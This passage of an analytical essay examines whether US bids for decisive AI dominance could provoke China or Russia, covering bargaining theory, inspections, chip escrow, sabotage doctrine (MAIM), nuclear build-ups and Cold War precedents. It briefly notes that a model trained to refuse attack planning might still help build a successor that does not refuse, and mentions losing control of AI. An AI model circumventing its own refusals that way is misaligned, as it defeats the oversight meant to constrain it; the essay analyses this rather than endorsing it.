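On the same assumptions, a leader that was 99 percent sure of winning would insist on at least 9,120 units, leaving the rival no more than 880. That is still far better for the rival than 1 unit, so a late offer could suit both sides. But a leader that sure of winning would have the least reason to keep its word, and Aschenbrenner's late offer would come from a leader close to that sure.

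An early agreement has to last longer, through more elections and changes in technology. Forethought suggests both countries could agree to grow in proportion to each other, so that each could punish small violations before the other became too strong. This would work only if both could see what the other was doing and no single violation could be decisive. It would also mean giving up the commanding lead that a dominance strategy aims for.

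Starting early is not enough if the weaker side gives up its bargaining power at the beginning. Ukraine negotiated while the warheads were still on its territory, but it had nothing comparable to bargain with after they left.

### Leaving the rival's deterrent intact

The worked case assumed that the leader would later take everything the rival couldn't defend. In Powell's version, the rival can expect to keep more, because a war would harm the leader too. The leader can therefore credibly promise to leave the rival anything that wouldn't be worth fighting a war to seize.

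With the same numbers, the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning a later war, so that war would be worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 to it, minus its own costs. The table shows how the leader's costs protect a rival that values fighting now at 25.

| Cost of a later war to the leader | Most it can credibly leave the rival later | Peace, at most | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 14.5 | Fight |
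| 15 | 19.5 | 29.5 | Can accept |
| 60 | 64.5 | 74.5 | Can accept |

A nuclear deterrent can make the leader's promise believable even if the rival thinks the leader is dishonest. In Powell's model, if war always destroyed more than half of what the two sides were competing for, no shift in power could make it rational to attack. But a decisive advantage lets the leader fight with almost no losses, so the more completely the strategy succeeds, the less reason the rival has to believe the leader's promises.

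The leader could avoid this by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to do so, because it could prevent an attack. In earlier European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The equivalent for a leader in AI would be to accept limits on its missile defence and submarine tracking. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for a similar reason.

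This would be hard to defend in American politics, because a president would have to leave American cities exposed to Chinese missiles when engineers said the cities could be protected. It would also conflict with other ways of preventing an attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a country can't protect itself as fully as possible and also stay vulnerable to reassure its rival.

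Even a working deterrent might do little to stop the gradual weakening described earlier, so leaders who fear being weakened this way more than they fear an invasion could still reject the offer.

If the leader would not preserve the rival's deterrent, the rival might try to. Fearon points out that a declining state would have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in. An automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter would be one way to make that commitment. It might reduce the pressure for a preventive war, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous.

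### Handing over things the leader cannot take back

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits involve money, medicines or access to AI models. For example, GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Such a fund could give many countries a reason to support the leader. But a rival that feared for its survival would worry that the leader could stop the payments, and that the money might not help it defend itself.

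In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. Examples of power-sharing include giving a rival a model's weights or a veto over how the leader develops AI. Justen thinks benefits alone might not be enough for the United States to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI.

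Whether the leader can later withdraw a benefit matters just as much. An American company can within seconds cut off access to a model running on its own servers, but it can't take back a vaccine formula or a copy of the weights. When Russia broke its promise about Ukraine's borders, it could not take back the nuclear fuel Ukraine had received, because Ukraine had already burned it.

The leader has reasons to prefer benefits that it can withdraw, even though the rival would find irrevocable ones more credible. Mueller argues that rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. If the United States gave China everything at the start, it would have nothing left to withhold, and it might be arming a country that meant to cheat.

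Escrow might satisfy both sides. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise to its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, which would give the rival leverage.

The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than whatever it could gain by breaking the deal. In the worked case, the leader would gain roughly 20 by breaking a guarantee worth 20, so the chips would have to be worth more than that. But 20 percent of everything at stake in a world of powerful AI could exceed the value of all the chips that exist today. An aggressive leader might also try to seize the chips as it attacked its rival, though it would have to succeed in both places at once. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely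 to agree to anything like it today.

If China accepted the offer's strict limits on its AI, it would also become less able to resist the next demand. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, before the war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Finland refused to give the Soviets a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more.

Smaller steps could make an offer easier to accept. Powell reports a later result by Fearon that two states bargaining over territory never fight if each small transfer changes the military balance only slightly. Justen similarly proposes that China at first pause its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. But small steps can still lead to a country's defeat. In Fearon's result, the stronger side keeps demanding as much as the weaker side will accept without a war.

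### Checking on the leader

Inspectors thoroughly verified Libya's side of the 2003 bargain, but Libya had no comparable way to check what Western governments would do later. To avoid the same imbalance, an AI deal would need inspections of the leading state as well as its rival.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival could trust the offer only after confirming that the leader's known AI systems could not or would not help to trample it, and that the leader had no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might require foreign inspectors to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Even if the inspectors approved a model, its owner could cheaply retrain it after they left.

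Patell and Guest also consider building the promise into the technology. Developers could train models to refuse any request that would violate another country's sovereignty, or design weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. But nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help invent a sensor that made one possible, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

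Changes to American law would be less ambitious and could start sooner. Under current law, presidents can carry out some covert operations while telling only a few members of Congress, or sometimes none until later. Patell and Guest suggest tightening those rules and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A president could break such a law, but would then risk conflict at home as well as abroad. Tighter rules would also make Amodei's plan to weaken autocracies from the inside harder to carry out in secret, which might reassure those autocracies.

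These measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have such weapons.

Inspections can reveal a broken promise but don't provide a way to punish it, so they are most useful while the rival can still respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them at that stage. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large AI training runs and dangerous research, and its members would rely on verification because they don't trust one another. If the agreement worked, neither country would gain the decisive advantage that makes later promises hard to believe.

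### Giving other countries a stake

Other countries could strengthen a guarantee if they had a reason to enforce it and the means to do so. The countries that signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia had promised only to respect Ukraine's borders themselves and to consult, so they lost little by refusing to fight.

America's allies might have more influence over an AI deal. Mueller suggests that even a coalition without China could reassure Beijing if its members seemed likely to restrain the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could promise to stop supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment if it broke its guarantee. They would need courage to do this to the country that protects them, and the threat would weaken if AI and robots allowed the United States to make everything itself.

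China is also gathering partners. In July 2026, it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. A large group of countries that depended on Chinese technology would have an interest in how the United States treated China. If the United States broke a promise to China before gaining a decisive advantage, these countries could make the consequences worse, but they probably couldn't stop it once it had that advantage. China's partners also give it somewhere else to turn if it refuses the offer.

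## What could China or Russia do before they lost, and what have they done so far?

China and Russia could resist an American lead in AI in many ways short of nuclear war, and so far they have kept to the milder ones. China has copied American technology, restricted exports of minerals and built more nuclear missiles. Russia has developed weapons that can evade missile defences. Nobody has publicly documented an attack by either country meant to halt an American AI project, and most of their nuclear preparations began before advanced AI became a military concern.

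### Copying

Stealing the leader's model takes fewer resources than any other response to falling behind, and it is the only one that could close the gap at once. But a stolen model is of little use without the chips to run it, and it goes out of date when the leader trains the next one.

There are many public cases of copying. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. The following month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

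A government that expects to copy the leading country has a reason not to attack it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be a "fast follower", content to let Americans reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to do the same if China gets AGI first, by stealing or reverse engineering the technology.

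Theft can still escalate, because a hacker who breaks in to copy a model may also be able to damage it. A company that discovers the intruder might not know whether to expect theft or sabotage.

### Trade retaliation

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Makers of chips and weapons need both, so China can withhold them to make American hardware scarcer and give Washington a reason to relax its own export controls.

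The United States first broadly restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In July 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls.

The largest clash came in October 2025, when China announced rare-earth controls that covered products made abroad with Chinese materials and singled out advanced chips and military AI for case-by-case review. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

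This episode shows that trade retaliation can escalate, but also that it can work. A government that can win concessions with minerals has less reason to try something more dangerous. But the leverage may not last, because each use encourages the United States to find other suppliers.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers some models, agents and computing clusters, and it also covers deploying restricted models overseas. It excludes technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

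The proposal gives China another bargaining tool. It also suggests that Chinese officials think they have AI worth protecting and do not believe they have already lost.

### More nuclear weapons, and faster ones

A rival that fears for its deterrent can build more warheads, make them harder to find or prepare to launch them sooner. China is doing all three. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China's nuclear modernisation has accelerated in recent years and that it is producing more warheads for future missiles.

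Having more warheads helps even against a very capable attacker. In the earlier example where each warhead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving, expanding an arsenal from 600 to 1,000 warheads would raise the chance of at least one arriving from 45 to 63 percent.

China is also shortening the time it needs to respond. The Pentagon's December 2025 report says Chinese satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to commanders within three or four minutes. A missile from the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive, so China could launch its silo-based missiles before they were hit. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that China may also be deploying more of its warheads.

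Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The drawback is that automation leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. China has publicly leaned against automation. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

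The American reaction to China's military build-up adds to the danger. The Pentagon called the build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). Officials who feel more vulnerable are likely to ask for more missile defence, which gives China a reason to build more missiles.

#### Is China reacting to AI?

The dates suggest that AI did not start China's nuclear build-up. Researchers found the country's three new silo fields in satellite images in 2021. That November, a year before the release of ChatGPT, the Pentagon forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its forecast for 2030 is still about the same. If fear of AI had greatly sped up China's plans, the forecast would probably have risen, unless a shortage of plutonium or factory space held production back.

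Zhang uses Chinese sources to offer an older explanation. Since the 1960s, the size and shape of China's force have depended on whom its leaders saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and they now see the United States as their main adversary.

American missile defence is another concern. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and China has long worried that an American first strike could leave it with too few missiles to overwhelm even a modest defence. In 2021, China tested a glide vehicle that travelled around the world before descending. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, and most American defences face north.

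Still, silos and early-warning satellites built for these reasons would also help against an attacker with better AI. If China began to fear such an attacker, the first sign might only be more of what it is already doing.

### The argument that rivals would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would attack a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence. This is the best-known prediction of how rivals would respond. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

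They distinguish two kinds of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome nuclear deterrence, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a rival could not rely on the leader's good intentions. They say Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

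The rival could not safely wait to see how large the lead became, either. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the decisive jump to come from "intelligence recursion", a fully automated form of recursive self-improvement that could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The leader might also lose control of its own AI, which would threaten everyone, so even its allies would have reason to intervene.

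The rival would also have the means. Large data centres give off too much heat to be easily buried, and AI laboratories have weak security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses. A rival could start by spying, then covertly sabotage the AI project, perhaps by having an insider spoil a training run. It could move on to overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and then to missile strikes. Finally, it could threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

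If every power knows that its rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, each should expect such a bid to fail and so not make one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction. But the threat is to wreck the project before it succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb.

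*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments make the threat of sabotage more predictable by discussing which activities would provoke it and by agreeing to inspections. It also warns against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner wants almost the opposite, with American laboratories guarded like military sites. By the paper's reasoning, his security programme would look to China like preparation for a bid for dominance.

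The record so far shows general preparation for sabotage. In 2024, American agencies said a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into energy, water and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Western officials blamed Russia for incendiary parcels that caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. Neither case targeted AI companies, but a country that could cut off a city's electricity might also be able to cut off a data centre's.

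### Would sabotage work?

Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM requires.

Suppose a spy agency examines 100 AI projects, five of which are close to a dangerous breakthrough. If it correctly identifies 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of the projects it wants to attack will be harmless.

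Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but without inspections, a rival with bad information might still attack too early or notice the danger too late.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a red line is also harder to draw for AI than for a nuclear attack, because AI improves by degrees. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond.

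Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion can be the red line, and that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be.

The line may be hard to apply. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, though people were still involved. No known sabotage followed. Rivals may have decided that AI-assisted research falls short of the line, or they may not accept the line at all. If AI takes over the remaining human work gradually, there may be no clear point at which a rival has to decide whether to act.

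Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on cyberattacks, the weak supply chain and the concentration of computing power in very large sites. They add that a country forced to protect everything would have less to spend on research.

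Dispersal also conflicts with secrecy. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that keeping a superintelligence project secret would probably mean concentrating it in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack. It would be hard for the United States to spread its computing power over hundreds of sites while also securing its most important work in a handful.

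Some critics think that the threat of sabotage wouldn't deter even if it were credible. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues argue that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the leading country and push it towards less alarming methods. They add that if it continued anyway, its rivals would know what it intended.

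These objections weaken the claim that MAIM would be stable more than they weaken the prediction that a desperate rival would try sabotage. A sabotage attempt that failed or hit the wrong project could still start a war.

### Taiwan

China could cut off most of the world's supply of leading AI chips by blockading Taiwan, or by threatening shipping until insurers and crews stayed away. If American computing power doubled every year, a year without new chips would leave the United States with half the computing power it had expected. It would still have its existing chips and models.

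A blockade of Taiwan would be very dangerous for China, because American forces might try to break it. It would also cut off the Taiwanese chips that Chinese manufacturers use. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would add to the existing tension and make a crisis more likely to escalate into war.

In December 2025, China's military rehearsed blocking Taiwan's main ports. But China claimed the island decades before anyone built AI chips there, and its military held similar exercises in 2022, before the current AI race began. AI gives China another motive to act against Taiwan, and the United States another motive to defend it.

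### Strikes on data centres

Data centres are now military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its conflict with the United States, not to win an AI race. Mueller argues that China or the United States might likewise attack the other's AI sector in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

A strike meant to stop the leader would mainly delay it. If a country doubles its computing power every year, losing half of it sets the country back one year, and losing 80 percent sets it back a little over two. With its chip factories intact, it might recover faster. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would therefore have reason to hit the chip supply as well, turning a limited strike into a much larger war.

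The attacker could also be the United States. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records that CNAS suggested such strikes in its report to stop China from reaching AGI first, and that critics called the idea reckless. CNAS doesn't speak for the US government, but Chinese planners who take its report seriously have a reason to protect their data centres and prepare a response.

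### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

A nuclear threat is easy to make and might frighten the country leading in AI into slowing down or offering better terms. Russia has made such threats over Ukraine. President Putin put nuclear forces on higher alert days after the 2022 invasion began, and that September he said his threats were not a bluff. Western governments kept their own troops out and delayed sending some long-range weapons, but they continued to arm Ukraine.

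Threatening nuclear war over AI would be harder. A government would have to explain why the next training run was worth a nuclear war when the last one wasn't. China would also have to contradict its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If the country leading in AI didn't believe the threat, its rival would have to back down or do something to prove it was serious.

James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a nuclear power can answer any serious enough coercion with nuclear risk or "piecemeal nuclear use". A rival might explode one weapon over the ocean as a warning, or high above a country to damage its electrical grid. This would show resolve and might disable data centres, but it would invite nuclear retaliation.

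Neither China nor Russia has used a nuclear weapon in war, so their past behavior doesn't show what either would do. *The Manhattan Trap* calls Chinese nuclear policy particularly hard to predict in a race for superintelligence.

### When is a preventive attack likely?

Mueller argues that leaders would attack only if they had a motive and deterrence failed. The motive would be strongest if a competitor seemed about to win sole control of AGI and the leaders thought that falling behind threatened their state's survival. Deterrence would fail if they judged an attack better than the alternatives despite the risks.

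He thinks major war would remain the easiest thing to deter, because the harm it would do is obvious. Small or deniable attacks worry him more. Deterrence by defence depends on the attacker having something to lose, since an attempt that risks almost nothing may be worth making even if it will probably fail. An attacker risks far less in a cyberattack than in an air raid, and the victim may never prove who was responsible.

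A threat to respond in kind may also fail against a country that is losing. Mueller writes that, in chess terms, such a country might happily trade its rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed a leading American AI cluster and lost a weaker one of its own in return, it could gain from the exchange. The United States would have to threaten something else that China valued, which would raise the stakes.

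Other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster, more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when each side can misjudge the other. Miles Brundage thinks racing itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A cornered rival complicates both views, because a slower race would give it more time to find a peaceful way out but also more time to prepare an attack.

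Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely. The newsletter Import AI concluded from a RAND paper on the same question that the risk depends on whether leaders believe powerful AI is coming. Officials need to understand what is coming to prepare for it, but those who are most convinced may be the most tempted to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give a similar reason for the present calm, which is that superintelligence is still only theoretical and many policymakers probably regard it as science fiction. The researchers think governments might risk nuclear war if they saw a rival's AI improving itself at great speed. If the researchers are right, the lack of attacks so far is weak evidence about how China or Russia would behave later.

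China may not yet see itself in a race of this kind. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories would be slower to panic about an American breakthrough. But the finding also means that Chinese leaders could change their minds suddenly.

Root (2026) models the race as a series of mathematical games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In these games, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the race less stable, while shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. The games can show which choices follow from given payoffs, but not how Chinese or Russian leaders would value the outcomes.

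### Has anyone tested this in an exercise?

In the most relevant published exercise, participants played American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots, in which a simulated national security adviser led discussions about what to recommend to the president. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted government support.

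Participants who expected a large first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses and were more willing to consider steps that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

This supports the idea that belief in a decisive advantage makes people take more risks. But the participants were on the American side, reacting to a Chinese programme, and no team played a nuclear power that was losing. The scenario also gave China a bold new effort instead of a failing deterrent.

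TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which teams on both sides each believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable wealth and power. This simulation, too, covered the race itself, when both teams could still hope to win.

CNAS has called for an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but this would again test American behaviour. No published exercise appears to test the dominance strategies' central prediction about whether China or Russia would accept an offer, wait or attack when facing certain defeat in AI.

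### Why Russia is a different case

Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile but no company near the frontier of AI. It could lose its security because of an AI race in which it barely competes.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Own AI sector | Some months behind the public frontier | Far behind |
| Use of a stolen model | Has engineers and many chips to run and improve it | Has few advanced chips to run it on |
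| Trade leverage over AI | Strong, especially in rare earths | Weak, and already under heavy sanctions |
| AI sector to lose in retaliation | Large | Small |
| Warheads in military stockpile | 620 | 4,400 |

China can respond to an American lead by copying, bargaining or trying to catch up. Russia has far fewer options. After the United States banned most imports of Russian enriched uranium, which many American reactors relied on, Russia restricted sales of it in November 2024. This is a nuisance for the American power industry, but it hardly helps Russia keep up in AI.

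Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting its rivals. MAIM would also be less mutual in Russia's case, because Russia could sabotage an American AI project but the United States would have few comparable Russian projects to sabotage in return.

#### Weapons built to get past a shield

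Russia has long prepared for the possible failure of its deterrent, and says it is doing so because of missile defence. In March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences. Avangard entered service in 2019. In October 2025, Russia said Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in a test, and days later it announced a test of the Poseidon torpedo.

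Russia developed these weapons to give itself other ways to reach American cities, because Putin worried that the United States would one day be able to attack without suffering retaliation. A decisive AI advantage would create a similar fear. Russia neither attacked the United States nor gave in, which is some evidence that a nuclear power can adapt when it has decades to do so, but an AI race might give it only a few years.

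#### The 2024 doctrine

In November 2024, Putin approved a revised statement of when Russia might use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing its border. An attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support now counts as a joint attack.

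Russia made these changes because of Ukraine, but some of the terms could apply to AI. The new version keeps an older clause that covers enemy action against important state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. An AI-assisted intrusion into its command network or a mass attack by autonomous drones might qualify.

Russia does not always act on such terms. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged or destroyed some of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the attack left nearly all of its nuclear force intact, so this is weak evidence of what Russia would do if that force were about to fail.

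#### After New START

Russia could also expand its deployed force faster than China could, because it has many warheads in storage and missiles with room to carry more of them. New START limited this until February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. After the treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

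Either government could end this restraint without breaking a treaty. Inspections stopped in 2020 and have not resumed. The nuclear dialogue promised for Shenzhen in November would let the two governments discuss AI and missile defence, but they have not yet reached an agreement.

#### What the dominance texts leave out

The main texts barely consider Russia. Aschenbrenner mentions it only in passing. Anthropic's *2028* describes a contest between America and China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports using AI to help defend Ukraine. But he ranks autocracies mainly by their AI industries, and argues that those without frontier AI companies pose a different and smaller risk than China.

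That ranking makes sense if the worry is that an autocracy will win the race. But for judging which country might lash out as it loses, the nuclear arsenal matters more than the AI industry, so Russia belongs near the top. A deal tailored to China could also fail to offer what Russia wants, because Russian leaders might care more about Ukraine, NATO and the survival of their government than about a share of AI's benefits.

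Russia has one strong reason to wait. Its arsenal is harder to destroy than China's, so it should feel militarily cornered later than China. It could also rely on Chinese AI, much of which is free to download. But if the entente strategy put China further behind, Russia would fall further behind too.

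## Do the historical precedents support the strategies?

The precedents only partly support the strategies. Several nuclear powers have lost power relative to a rival without starting a war, but none lost it as quickly and completely as China or Russia would if a dominance strategy succeeded.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. According to *Situational Awareness*, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

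The Gulf War is good evidence about conventional armies, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a single bomb from research-reactor fuel, and the war stopped it. If Iraq had already had a few working bombs, the coalition might not have dared to gather more than half a million troops nearby.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and set hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells on fire, but it kept its chemical warheads in reserve. The United States had threatened severe retaliation, and the coalition's declared aim was only to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein could therefore hope to stay in power even after losing the war, and he did. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had standing authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad suffered a nuclear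 attack. The coalition's limited aims may have prevented a much worse war.

### Trading benefits for restraint

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both compare their offers to nuclear diplomacy. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, with American military power behind the bargain, and calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". Amodei likens his offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953.

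The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the bargain its lasting form. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. President Kennedy had feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today.

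The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked mainly with countries that had no nuclear weapons, and many of them had a protector. Japan and West Germany could rely on the American arsenal. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under pressure from the United States, whose support they needed. China and Russia don't depend on American protection, so Washington can't threaten to withdraw it.

South Africa is the only country that has given up nuclear weapons it built itself. It dismantled six bombs around 1990, as the white minority government prepared to negotiate an end to its rule. But the government no longer feared a Soviet-backed invasion, and no stronger enemy was demanding the bombs.

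Sharing a technology can also help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water.

The treaty's origins also fit the strategies poorly. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together while Soviet nuclear forces were catching up, so it is an example of two rivals agreeing to restrain everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) proposes an arrangement closer to the treaty, in which the United States and China would use their joint lead in AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

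### Could there be another 1991?

The end of the Cold War is the best precedent for the strategies. The Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, gave up its allies in Eastern Europe, failed to keep up with the United States and then broke apart, without attacking anyone outside its borders.

The Soviet Union could retreat from Eastern Europe partly because its nuclear deterrent still worked. It had more than 30,000 warheads at the end of the 1980s, so Mikhail Gorbachev could withdraw troops without fearing an invasion. The country's decline was also slow, with growth weakening since the 1970s. The armed forces consumed perhaps 15 percent or more of its output, so retreat offered Gorbachev a way to save money and rescue the system.

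The West made Soviet retreat easier. President George H. W. Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall fell, and West Germany provided about 15 billion marks in grants and credit connected with the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Gorbachev also expected his government to survive. By the time its survival was clearly in doubt, much of what hardliners wanted to defend had already gone. In August 1991, they moved against Gorbachev rather than the West. They detained him and tried to take over the government, but the coup collapsed within three days.

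Historians disagree about the main cause of the Soviet retreat. If it was American military pressure, the Soviet case supports Amodei's "stick" of military superiority. If it was economic decline, that support is weaker. If it was Gorbachev's own beliefs, the strategies would depend on a kind of leader that democracies can't expect to find in Beijing or Moscow.

Few of these conditions would hold today. Russia still has a secure arsenal, but a rival's decisive AI advantage would make it vulnerable. China's economy is larger relative to that of the United States than the Soviet economy was, and by most estimates China spends less than 2 percent of its output on its armed forces, so it has less need to retreat to save money. Both countries could also fall behind within a few years.

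Russian and Chinese leaders have studied 1991 as well. Vladimir Putin has called the Soviet collapse a geopolitical catastrophe, and Russian officials say NATO broke assurances from 1990 when it expanded eastwards. Historians still argue about what Western officials promised, but no treaty ruled out expansion. Xi Jinping reportedly told party officials in 2012 that the Soviet party fell because nobody had been man enough to resist. He would probably see an "eternal 1991" as a plan to bring down his own party and keep it from returning.

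Amodei acknowledges that the victory didn't last. In the same essay, he writes that the final triumph of liberal democracy hasn't happened, that trade failed to liberalise China, and that a second Cold War seems to be coming. He hopes democracies can use AI to make their next advantage more durable. But Gorbachev never had to accept that his country would be permanently inferior, and a rival that did would have more reason to resist.

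### The American nuclear monopoly

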